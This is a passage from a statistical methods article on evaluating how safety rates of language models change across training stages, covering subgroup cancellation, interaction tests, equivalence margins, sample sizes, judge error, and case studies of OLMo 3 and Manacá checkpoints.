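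The table above shows cancellation between subgroups, where the flips in each direction are concentrated in recognizable kinds of request. An evaluator can therefore describe what got worse, and a developer can try to fix it. This kind of cancellation usually matters most for safety.

Changes can also cancel between stages. If the unsafe rate rises at DPO and then falls by the same amount at RL, a comparison of SFT with RL shows no change. Latif and colleagues found partial cancellation in the Instruct branch of OLMo 3. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% after SFT, rose at DPO, and fell to 3.9% after RL.

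Even a complete return of the average does not mean that the same items returned. Item 2 in the earlier five-row table was safe after SFT, unsafe after DPO and safe after RL, whereas item 3 turned safe at DPO and stayed that way. An evaluator can count the items that flipped and flipped back from three flip counts:

items that flipped at both steps = (flips at step 1 + flips at step 2 − flips from first to last) / 2.

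For the five-row table, the formula gives (2 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 1, and that one item is item 2. It works because a yes/no label differs between the end points only if it flipped at exactly one of the two steps.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a score for this kind of reversal. The study trained models for safety and then for helpfulness, and compared them with models trained only for safety or only for helpfulness. "Safety persistence" is the fraction of the safety gain that survives the helpfulness stage:

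(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

A score of 0 means that the second stage reversed the whole gain, and a score of 1 means that it left average safety unchanged. In this study, the gains persisted. But the score is a ratio of averages, so a score of 1 can occur with any amount of cancellation between items. The ratio also becomes unstable when the original gain is small.

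Finally, changes in different measures can cancel out when one score combines them. For example, a hypothetical test might have 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and a training stage might make the model refuse 20 more of each. For simplicity, any response to a harmful prompt other than a refusal counts as unsafe.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
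| Harmless prompts answered | 225 of 250 | 205 of 250 |
| Unsafe rate | 20% | 10% |
| Over-refusal rate | 10% | 18% |
| Combined accuracy | 85.6% | 85.6% |

The unsafe rate falls by 10 points, over-refusal rises by 8, and combined accuracy stays at 385 correct responses out of 450. The model has simply become more likely to refuse. If the evaluator averaged the accuracies of the two groups instead of pooling the prompts, the score would rise from 85% to 86%, so even the direction of the change can depend on the weighting.

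*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of which training examples influence a model's behavior, reports an aggregate safety score that averages nine benchmarks. The benchmarks cover refusal of harmful prompts, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), over-refusal, stereotyping and hazardous knowledge, and all are scored so that higher means safer. In a plain average of nine benchmarks, a 9-point drop on one lowers the aggregate by 1 point, and a 9-point rise on any other cancels it.

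### The flat total depends on the mix of items

The +0.2 in the example depends on the 60/40 split between direct and role-play requests, which whoever assembled the test chose. If role-play makes up a share *w* of the items and the change within each kind stays the same, the net change in percentage points is

−5(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = −5 + 13*w*.

This is zero when *w* = 5/13, or about 38%. Other mixes would have produced confident conclusions in either direction:

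| Role-play share | Net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.4 | −4.1 to −0.7 |
| 40% | +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.9 |
| 70% | +4.1 | +1.9 to +6.3 |

The intervals here are calculated with the precision of the original subgroups, and only the weights differ. Depending on the weights, one evaluator could report that DPO made the model safer and another that it made the model less safe, even if both tested the same checkpoints and saw the same behavior on each kind of request.

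When there is a natural mix of item types, an evaluator can weight the results to match it. Amini and colleagues sampled 300 turns that repeated the previous type and 450 that did not, so that both groups would be large enough to analyze, and then weighted the results back to the proportions in each collection of conversations. Harmful requests have no such natural mix, because the proportions of each type in deployment are hard to know and people who want harmful help will shift to whatever wording works. A total with a 40% role-play share could summarize last month's traffic fairly but poorly predict next month's, so there is good reason to publish the subgroup changes as well as the total.

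### A limit set by the number of flips

Sometimes the flip counts alone can rule out serious cancellation. Take any subgroup of *m* tested items. At most *b* of its items can have turned unsafe, because only *b* items did so in the whole test, and at most *c* can have turned safe. Its net change therefore lies between −*c*/*m* and +*b*/*m*, and its size cannot exceed

max(*b*, *c*) / *m*.

If only 3 items in a 1,000-item test turned unsafe and 2 turned safe, the unsafe rate in any subgroup of 100 items can have changed by at most 3 percentage points. If 40 turned unsafe and 38 turned safe, the rate in a subgroup of 100 could have changed by as much as 40 points, a limit that rules out very little. For the 400 role-play requests, the limit is 10 points. The actual change of +8.0 points is close to that limit because nearly all of the 40 items that turned unsafe were role-play requests.

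The average size of the subgroup changes, ignoring their signs and weighted by each subgroup's share of the items, also cannot exceed the flip rate. In the example, this average is 0.6 × 5.0 + 0.4 × 8.0 = 6.2 points, and the flip rate is 7.8%. The same reasoning works with several responses per item, using the sum of the positive paired differences in place of *b* and the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones in place of *c*.

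A reader needs only *b*, *c* and the size of a subgroup to apply the limit, so it is useful even when a developer has not released item-level labels. But it is useless for small subgroups. If only ten items in a test turned unsafe, they could be all ten prompts about one type of weapon. The limit also applies only to the tested items and the labels the judge gave them.

### Testing whether subgroups moved in opposite directions

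When there are enough flips for cancellation to be possible, the natural next step is to estimate the difference between the subgroup changes. In the example that is 8.0 − (−5.0) = 13.0 points. The two subgroups contain different items, so the squared standard errors add:

standard error of the difference = √(1.01² + 1.53²) ≈ 1.83 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 9.4 to 16.6 points. With the paired bootstrap, an analyst can get the same quantity by drawing items within each subgroup and storing the difference on every resample. If a request appears in both a direct and a role-play version, the resampling should keep the two together.

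Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction, and medical researchers have studied interactions for decades to learn whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, says the key question is whether subgroup effects differ significantly from each other, and that trial reports should give the difference with a confidence interval. It also warns that tests for such differences usually have low power. In the example, the standard error of the difference is about twice that of the total, so estimating the difference as precisely as the total would take more than four times as many requests.

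Subgroups can differ without moving in opposite directions. If the unsafe rate rose by 2 points on direct requests and by 15 on role-play, the difference would again be 13 points, but the changes would not cancel. Medical statisticians reserve the term "qualitative interaction" for effects of opposite sign. For yes/no labels, *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* points out that different effect measures complicate comparisons between subgroups. A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 2% are equal as ratios but very different in percentage points. The direction of a change is easier to compare because a rise in percentage points is also a rise as a ratio.

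Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the standard test for opposite signs in 1985. Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, implements it for the statistical language R in a few lines:

1. Divide each subgroup's change by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the subgroups that rose, and separately for those that fell.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums as the test statistic, *Q*.

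With *k* subgroups, the p-value is

p = sum over *h* from 1 to *k* − 1 of P(*h* heads in *k* − 1 fair tosses) × P(χ²ₕ > *Q*),

where χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable, the sum of *h* squared standard normal values. *Q* is large only if there is strong evidence of a rise somewhere and also strong evidence of a fall somewhere else. In the example, the changes are 5.0 and 5.2 standard errors from zero, so *Q* is about 24.7 and p is about 0.0000003.

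For the two-subgroup version of this test, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend concluding at the 5% level that the true signs differ if the two estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. (This is not the Miller who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) The threshold is 1.64 rather than 1.96 because the estimates must also have opposite signs. The rule holds when the subgroups have no items in common, and also when the estimates are positively or mildly negatively correlated.

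They also warn against a bootstrap shortcut that declares opposite effects if the two resampled changes have the same sign in fewer than 5% of resamples. This shortcut is valid but less powerful than the simple rule when the subgroups are independent, and its error rate can take any value when they are correlated. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* applies the Gail–Simon test to differences between the two rows of a table, so entering one row per stage would discard the pairing. Held's function avoids this problem because the analyst supplies the changes and their standard errors directly.

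The Gail–Simon test requires a lot of evidence. In Held's example, one subgroup rises by 16.3 points (standard error 7.9) and three fall by 11.4, 4.7 and 15.1. The rise would be significant on its own, but the test's p-value is 0.088. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports the same value for the data that Gail and Simon analyzed. A newer approach, from *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017), separately tests whether every change could be zero or positive and whether every change could be zero or negative. It finds opposite signs only if it rejects both possibilities. On Gail and Simon's data, a test of this type gives p-values of 0.040 and 0.020. The larger p-value determines the result, which is just significant.

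A high p-value from any of these tests is weak evidence against cancellation. If neither subgroup has changed, the two-subgroup rule finds opposite signs only 0.5% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. It finds them only slightly more often when the true changes are small and opposite, so it can easily miss modest cancellation.

### Why "significant in one, not in the other" proves nothing

A significant result in one subgroup but not in another does not show that a training stage affected only the first, though people often draw that conclusion after testing each subgroup separately. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a counterexample in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant. Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard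 error, which is not. The difference is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so the data give no good reason to think that the effects differ.

The mistake is even easier to make when subgroups differ in size. If the unsafe rate falls by 3 points on both 600 direct requests and 150 role-play requests, with standard errors of 1 and 2 points respectively, only the fall on direct requests is significant, even though the estimates are identical. More generally, if both subgroups have changed by the same amount and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the change, exactly one of the two results will be significant half the time.

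Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, show that the shortcut works only if any real effect is large enough that the tests will almost certainly detect it. They also explain that no test can establish that a stage affected one subgroup and had no effect on another, because data can never show that a change is exactly zero. They propose asking instead whether the larger effect is more than a chosen multiple of the smaller one. For safety evaluations, an interval for each subgroup and one for the difference between them would usually be enough.

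### Chance findings among many subgroups

An evaluator who divides a test in enough ways will find subgroups that moved in opposite directions even if the training stage had no effect. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) retells the best-known example, from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths from vascular causes, which occurred in 804 of the 8,587 patients who received it and 1,016 of the 8,600 who did not. The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, while among Capricorns aspirin seemed to halve the death rate.

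The same mistake is easy to make with safety benchmarks, because an evaluator can combine AILuminate's 12 hazard types or SORRY-Bench's 44 categories with the style, language or length of the request. If an evaluator tests 12 independent subgroups at the 5% level and none has really changed, the chance of at least one significant result is 46%. With 44 subgroups it is 90%, and the chance of at least one significant rise and at least one significant fall is about 45%. A table of rises and falls without any test is even weaker evidence, since by chance alone about half of the subgroups that moved would have risen and half would have fallen.

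The easiest protection is to write down the subgroups, and the expected direction of change in each, before seeing any results. Peto would take a single subgroup analysis of this kind somewhat more seriously than the rest, but warns that a protocol listing several can still give importantly wrong answers. He also advises using the overall result as the guide to every subgroup. That advice fits this problem less well than it fits a drug that probably helps most patients to some degree. A training stage can contain thousands of examples of refusing direct requests alongside many of complying with requests for fiction, and there is no strong reason to expect results on both kinds of request to change in the same direction.

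The subgroups must also depend on the requests and not on how the model answered them. Suppose an analyst divides the 1,000 requests by their label after SFT. The 120 unsafe ones can only stay unsafe or improve, and their unsafe rate falls by 38/120, or 32 points. The 880 safe ones can only stay safe or get worse, and their unsafe rate rises by 40/880, or 4.5 points. Dividing the requests this way produces apparent cancellation between any two columns of labels with flips in both directions, even if both columns come from runs of the same checkpoint.

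When an analyst tests several planned subgroups, the Holm correction, published by Sture Holm in 1979, keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. The analyst sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass and the third fails, so the analyst does not test the fourth. The subgroups do not need to be independent.

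Correcting for multiple comparisons makes changes in small subgroups hard to detect. With 44 categories, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/44, or about 0.0011. The exact McNemar test needs at least 11 flips to reach that threshold, even if all are in the same direction, and a SORRY-Bench category has only ten base prompts. If all ten turned from safe to unsafe, p would be 0.002, which is not significant after correction. An evaluator who wants to test for opposite changes across these categories has to merge them into a few broad groups beforehand or write more prompts.

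Another correction is to use simultaneous bootstrap intervals, which are wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true changes at once. For each paired bootstrap resample, the analyst calculates how many standard errors each subgroup's change is from its original estimate and records the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these recorded distances replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for the standard errors. For 12 independent subgroups, it would be about 2.86. If direct and role-play requests had been two of 12 planned subgroups, their intervals would widen to about −7.9 to −2.1 and +3.6 to +12.4, and both would still exclude zero. The method suits overlapping subgroups, such as a hazard type and a style that share many requests, because the resamples preserve the overlap and the multiplier is smaller than it would be for independent subgroups. It does not work for a subgroup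 without flips, because the standard error is zero.

**Partial pooling.** This approach pulls each subgroup's estimate toward the overall change, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. In its simplest form,

adjusted change = overall change + *B* × (subgroup change − overall change), where *B* = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here SE is the standard error of the subgroup's change, and τ is the typical spread of the true changes between subgroups, which the analyst estimates from the data. If τ is 3 points, the role-play change of +8.0, with its standard error of 1.5, shrinks only to about +6.4. A change of +10 in a subgroup of 30 prompts, with a standard error of 5, shrinks to +2.8. Shrinkage is a sensible way to decide which of 44 categories to investigate first. But estimating τ requires a fair number of subgroups, and shrinkage pulls real opposing changes toward an average near zero, as well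 as those due to chance.

Finding the same pattern in requests that weren't used to discover it is more convincing than any of these corrections. If the role-play result came from a search, the evaluator can write new role-play requests by the same method, give them to the same two checkpoints and run one test. About 150 requests would give a 90% chance of detecting a true rise of 8 points, assuming the same flip rate. It would be wise to write more, because luck probably explains part of the change in a subgroup that stood out in a search. If the true rise is only 5 points, the test needs about 410 requests for the same chance. If new requests are too expensive, the evaluator can split the original set at random, search one half and confirm on the other.

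Amini and colleagues ran such a check. They fixed their decision rules, scored 750 test turns from each of two collections of conversations, and then scored a fresh 750 from each. The interval for the difference between the two subgroups excluded zero every time, for both language models on both collections. The changes within single subgroups were less dependable. Four of the 16 intervals included zero, and Amini and colleagues counted the result for one model on one collection as only partly confirmed. The fresh turns from the recorded meetings came from the same 36 series of meetings as the originals, so the check could not establish whether the pattern extends to new speakers. Role-play requests written from the old templates would have the same weakness.

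## When a flat result supports a claim of no change

A flat average has four possible explanations. Gains on some items may have cancelled out losses on others, the training stage may have changed nothing, the test may have had too few items to detect a change, or the measure may have been unable to register one. A developer who claims that nothing changed needs evidence against the other three explanations, and a high p-value does not provide it.

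### Absence of evidence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a medical trial "negative" when its result is not significant, because the word implies that the trial showed there is no difference. One of their examples is a comparison of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100. Even if the difference they were looking for existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result, no higher than if there were no difference at all. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

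The same mistake can hide a real effect. Altman and Bland also describe a review of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Combined, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but only five showed a significant effect on their own, and doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value.

McNemar's test can give a p-value of 1 even when two models disagree on many items. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model and compares the model with four others. The final model and one of the others, Tucano2-qwen, each refused 17 of 184 requests that a model should answer, but no request was refused by both. The exact McNemar test gives p = 1, and Menezes and colleagues rightly say only that the test cannot distinguish the two rates. The published counts give a standard error of 3.2 points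 for the difference, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 points.

### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators have long faced the same problem, because the maker of a generic drug must show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference, so a maker could pass most easily by running a small, imprecise study. Schuirmann (1987), of the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends a different procedure in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. It starts by assuming that the drugs differ by too much, and the maker needs data to show otherwise.

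The analyst first fixes an equivalence margin *M*, the largest change that would still count as no change in practice. The starting assumption is that the true change is at least that large, and the analyst needs evidence against it in both directions. With enough items for the normal approximation, the two conditions are:

- (net change + *M*) / standard error > 1.645, which is evidence that the rate did not fall by *M* or more
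- (*M* − net change) / standard error > 1.645, which is evidence that the rate did not rise by *M* or more

Each condition is a one-sided test at the 5% level. The analyst can claim equivalence only if both hold, which means the whole 90% interval must lie between −*M* and +*M*. A 90% interval is enough because the true change cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the risk of a false claim is still at most 5%. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the stricter 95% interval, which lowers the maximum risk to 2.5%.

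In the invented example, the unsafe rate rose by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.88, so the 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to +1.7 points. The total passes with a margin of 3 points, where the two ratios are 3.6 and 3.2, but fails with a margin of 1 point, where they are 1.4 and 0.9. Failing leaves open whether the rate changed by a point or more, and a larger test of the same two checkpoints might still establish equivalence.

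When Schuirmann wrote, many drug companies were using a different argument. They tested for a difference and concluded that the drugs were equivalent if the result was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. People are likely to defend a flat safety result in the same way, by saying that the change was not significant and the test was large.

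Schuirmann shows that this approach can reject equivalence because a study is more precise. If the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10, the drugs count as equivalent when the standard error is 6, because the difference is not significant, but not when it is 2, because the same difference becomes significant. The two one-sided tests more sensibly reverse both results, because in Schuirmann's small study the 90% interval would reach 20.9 in the first case, which is beyond the margin, and only 13.6 in the second. The older approach can also produce too many false claims of equivalence. At worst, the risk is 6.0% in a study with 10 degrees of freedom (about 12 patients) and 9.6% with 40, and it approaches 20% as studies grow.

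### Claiming that a model is no less safe

A stage that made a model much safer would fail an equivalence test. Developers who only want to claim that the model is no less safe can drop the test for a fall and keep the test for a rise, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) notes that non-inferiority trials were once called clinical equivalence trials, although they are concerned with only one direction. The FDA guidance does not cover drug safety, but the EMA draft does, and it defines non-inferior safety as no unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction.

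Both agencies look at the end of the 95% interval that is worse for the new drug. In the invented example, that end is +1.9 points, so the DPO checkpoint would pass with a margin of 3 points and narrowly pass with a margin of 2.

A model can pass a non-inferiority test and still be measurably less safe than before. Suppose that responses to 15 of 1,000 requests change from safe to unsafe and 3 change from unsafe to safe. The unsafe rate rises by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from +0.4 to +2.0. The rise is statistically significant, but the model passes because the whole interval is below the 3-point margin. The FDA guidance includes a similar case, in which a drug meets the standard even though it is measurably worse than its comparator. A developer who reports only that the new checkpoint was "non-inferior at 3 points" would omit the more informative finding that the unsafe rate rose.

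Small losses can also add up. If each of four stages is allowed to be up to 3 points worse than the one before, the final model can be up to 12 points worse than the starting point without any stage failing. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing every later stage with the same checkpoint. They also need a separate margin for over-refusal.

### Choosing and defending a margin

Schuirmann writes that the margin should be set by experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not by the statistician!" According to EMA's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the new draft would replace, the margin should have both a clinical and a statistical justification, and no single rule fits every case.

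Like a clinical margin, the margin for a safety test needs a justification, which here depends on the harm that additional unsafe responses could do. If a deployed model receives 100,000 requests a month like those in the test, a margin of 1 point would allow up to 1,000 more unsafe responses every month. A developer might defend that number for crude insults, but hardly for instructions on growing a pathogen. A single margin is therefore difficult to justify for a benchmark that mixes the two, and separate margins by severity would be better.

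The margin can be in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A rise of 3 points increases an unsafe rate of 12% by a quarter, but it quadruples a rate of 1%. Points are the natural unit if the number of extra harmful responses matters most. A relative margin is better for catching the collapse of a safeguard that rarely failed before, but it requires many requests when the starting rate is low. For example, 25% of a 1% rate is only 0.25 points, and with a flip rate of 0.5%, showing equivalence within that margin would take about 6,900 requests.

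The FDA guidance suggests another way to defend a margin. It distinguishes the whole effect of the existing drug over a placebo, which it calls M1, from a smaller margin, M2, chosen to preserve enough of that effect. The equivalent of M1 for a language model is the gain from its earlier safety training. Suppose the base model in the invented example gave unsafe responses to 40% of the requests, and SFT reduced this to 12%. A margin of 28 points would allow DPO to undo the entire gain. If the developer wants to keep at least 90% of it, the margin is 2.8 points. Drug researchers usually have to estimate M1 from older trials, because giving patients a placebo would be unethical, but an evaluator can measure the gain directly by running the base checkpoint on the same requests.

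However the margin is justified, it has to be recorded before anyone sees the results. Someone who already knows that the interval ends at +1.7 can find a reason for a margin of 2. The size of the test doesn't justify a margin either. If the harm requires a margin of 1 point and 1,000 items are too few to support it, the evaluator needs more items.

### How many items a claim needs

Miller gives the number of items needed to detect a true change δ in a paired comparison. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power,

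*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²,

where *V* is the variance of a single item's paired difference. With one yes/no label per item at each stage and a small net change, *V* is almost exactly the flip rate. Solving for δ gives the smallest change that a test of a given size will detect 80% of the time:

δ = 2.80 × √(flip rate / *n*).

With a flip rate of 7.8% and 1,000 items, the smallest change the comparison could reliably detect is about 2.5 points. A true rise of 1 point would produce a significant result only about one time in five, so a non-significant result would be very weak evidence against a rise of that size.

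For an equivalence test with a true change of zero, the margin *M* replaces δ and the multiplier becomes (1.645 + 1.28)². The multiplier uses 1.28 instead of 0.84 because both one-sided tests must succeed, which splits the 20% risk of failure between them. The numbers below assume a flip rate of 7.8% and 80% power, and the last two rows use one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Aim | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
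|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a true change of this size | 680 | 1,530 | 6,100 |
| Show the model is no less safe, within this margin | 540 | 1,210 | 4,800 |
| Show equivalence within this margin | 740 | 1,670 | 6,700 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. With 1,000 items, the half-width of the 90% interval is about 1.45 points, so the invented test could not have shown equivalence within 1 point even if the observed change had been zero. The item counts in the table are for a true change of zero. If the unsafe rate has risen by 1 point, showing equivalence within 3 points takes about 1,200 items instead of 740.

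The required number of test items is proportional to the flip rate, which the evaluator has to guess or estimate from a pilot. It rises when the items include families of related requests and falls when each item gets repeated responses. Miller calculates that for 198 questions, collecting ten responses per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Correcting the covariance in Miller's example changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8. These formulas all rely on the normal distribution. For drug studies, which often have fewer than 60 participants, Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014) instead calculate power exactly in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*.

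### Equivalent averages with different parts

In the invented data below, the total passes with a margin of 3 points, but neither of its two subgroups does. Changes and intervals are in percentage points.

| Requests | Net change | 90% interval | Equivalent within 3? | No more than 3 worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5.0 | −6.7 to −3.3 | No | Yes |
| Role-play | +8.0 | +5.5 to +10.5 | No | No |
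| All | +0.2 | −1.3 to +1.7 | Yes | Yes |

Showing equivalence for the average therefore does not establish it for each subgroup. If every subgroup's change is within 3 points, though, the weighted average of those changes is too. A developer who wants to claim that a stage left safety unchanged on both direct and role-play requests should name the two subgroups in advance, set a margin for each, and make the claim only if both pass.

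No correction for multiple tests is necessary here, because every subgroup has to pass. The Holm correction is for analysts who will report a finding if any subgroup produces one. A false claim of no change would require at least one subgroup to pass by luck despite having really changed too much, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Requiring each subgroup to pass its own equivalence test reduces statistical power. Suppose neither subgroup has really changed, but their flip rates are 6.3% for direct requests and 10% for role-play, as in the example. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points in each subgroup, the evaluator needs about 600 direct requests and 950 role-play requests. The chance that both pass is then only 64%, and raising it to 80% takes about 750 direct requests and 1,180 role-play requests. With 12 independent subgroups that each have an 80% chance of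 passing, all 12 would pass only 7% of the time. A developer who cannot run a test that large can still claim equivalence for the total, provided they state that the claim covers only the total and report the subgroup intervals next to it.

### Floors, ceilings and insensitive measures

Even a large test with a strict margin cannot support a claim of no change if its measure would not detect one. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a difference, if one exists, assay sensitivity. According to the EMA draft, it matters especially for claims of equivalence because sloppy methods make two treatments look more alike, which helps a researcher trying to prove equivalence and hinders one trying to prove a difference.

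When a medical trial finds no difference between a new drug and an established one, the best check is a third group that receives a placebo. If the trial also shows no difference between the established drug and the placebo, it provides little evidence that the two drugs work equally well. Evaluators can do the same by scoring, on the same items, a checkpoint they know to be less safe, such as the base model or a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

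Floors and ceilings are common causes of low sensitivity. An unsafe rate of 0.5% cannot fall by 3 points, so a test meant to rule out a fall of that size will always pass. Menezes and colleagues trained six versions of their model with between 10% and 60% general-purpose data in the safety-training mix. The versions with 10%, 20% and 30% were all at the ceiling, each refusing 16 out of 16 harmful requests. Over the same range, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to about 15%, so the model was clearly becoming less inclined to refuse. Its refusals of harmful requests may have become less reliable too, since 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 79%. Harder requests, on which the model sometimes fails, would let the measured rate move in both directions.

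Errors by the judge shrink changes as well. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, at both stages. Then

measured unsafe rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × true unsafe rate,

and the measured change is only (*s* − *f*) times the true one. If the judge catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%, a true rise of 4.4 points looks like a rise of 3. The false alarms also create a floor. Menezes and colleagues counted 6 failures to refuse among 218 harmful requests, using an automatic detector of refusals. When they read the six responses, four turned out to be refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. Those four alone would have kept the measured rate at 1.8%, however safe the model became.

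A yes/no label can also hide a change in probability. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses, and its chance of starting an unsafe response to a certain kind of request rises from 10% to 40% between stages. If the evaluator sets the sampling temperature to zero, the model always picks its most likely first word, so it refuses at both stages and the label doesn't change. Users who run the model at ordinary settings would get four times as many unsafe responses. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so rounds probabilities to 0 or 1 and can shift the average. Sampling several responses at the deployed temperature would reveal the rise, as would recording the first word's probability in tests where the model answers without reasoning first.

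### Zero refusals out of 16

Several of these problems occurred together in the Manacá project. Before its developers found a method that worked, they tried using DPO to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt on the first version of the model, they paired good refusals with harmful responses the model had given. After 153 training steps, the training measurements showed the model favoring the refusal in nearly every pair. When Menezes and colleagues tested it on 16 harmful requests that were not in the training data, it refused none of them.

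They conclude that the model's responses "did not change at all" and that DPO can train perfectly while having no effect on behavior. They say this happens because the training measurements compare the probabilities of two complete texts, whereas a generated response depends heavily on its first token. They advise developers never to rely on these measurements without checking what the model writes.

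The advice is sound, but 16 requests are too few to show that nothing changed. Under the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* describes, the upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred in *n* trials is about 3/*n*, or 19% here. The upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is about 21%. If the DPO model refused one harmful request in ten on average, it would still refuse none of 16 about 19% of the time. The developers also saw no refusals on prompts from the training set, but they report only four such prompts.

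The comparison with the previous stage has the same weakness. *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, menezesbruno's model card for the first version, reports that the SFT model refused 0% of the held-out harmful requests before any safety training. With no refusals at either stage, there are no flips, and a bootstrap interval for the change would have zero width. Tango's interval runs from about −19 to +19 points. The lower half of that range is impossible if the SFT model really never refused, because a refusal rate can't fall below 0%. This test therefore could not have detected whether DPO made the model even more willing to help with harmful requests.

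The training measurements suggest that something did change. DPO's "reward" for a response is a constant, here 0.1, multiplied by the natural logarithm of how many times more likely training has made that response. The average reward for the preferred refusals was +0.85, so a typical refusal in the training data had become about e^8.5, or 5,000, times as likely as before. Even after this large shift, a response that started with a probability of one in a trillion may still never appear.

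The test is large enough to support a more modest conclusion, that this DPO run failed and dedicated safety fine-tuning worked much better. The developers wanted a model that refuses most harmful requests, and a true refusal rate of at most about 21% clearly falls short. The 16 requests were also enough to detect a large improvement. The model card reports a 75% refusal rate (12 of 16) after the safety fine-tuning, and the exact interval for that count starts at about 48%.

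Menezes and colleagues enlarged the test from 16 items to 218 harmful requests for the second version of the model because differences such as 93.8% against 75% were not reliable at the old size. But they carried over the earlier DPO result without rerunning it. If the old DPO checkpoint still exists, running it on the 218 requests would take little compute and settle most of the question. If it refused none of them, the upper limit on its refusal rate would fall from 21% to about 1.7%.

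## What comparisons of released checkpoints show

The least expensive way to compare training stages is to test checkpoints that a developer has already released. Researchers download the checkpoints, give each one the same prompts and label the responses. They can compare a dozen checkpoints without training anything, and other researchers can repeat the comparison on the same files.

Researchers who compare released checkpoints have no control over what changed between one checkpoint and the next. Ettinger and colleagues describe how each post-training stage of OLMo 3 has its own dataset and training method. The preference pairs for the Instruct model's DPO stage, for instance, include multi-turn conversations and favor concise answers. If the unsafe rate rises at that stage, the cause could be the DPO objective, the content of the pairs or the change in response length. Comparing the checkpoints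 can show that the rate rose, but it cannot separate these explanations.

Checkpoint names can be misleading about the order of training stages. OLMo 3 comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the developers started Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT and trained it on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning removed, although the names suggest that both versions start separately from Base. The step from Base to Instruct-SFT therefore covers two rounds of fine-tuning.

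### OLMo 3 from Base to RL

Latif and colleagues scored twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3: Base, three Instruct checkpoints, three Think checkpoints and five "RL-Zero" models, which are trained with RL directly from Base. Each checkpoint gave one response to each of 436 SORRY-Bench and 1,200 AILuminate prompts, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers. The last column below gives the rates from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which flags many more responses. All figures are percentages.

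| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Think-SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think-DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think-RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct-DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct-RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |

Both versions end up far safer than Base. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate falls by 36.0 points from Base to Instruct-SFT, but 30.1 points of that drop had already occurred by Think-SFT. A reader who mistook the Instruct rows for a separate branch would attribute the whole drop to the Instruct data.

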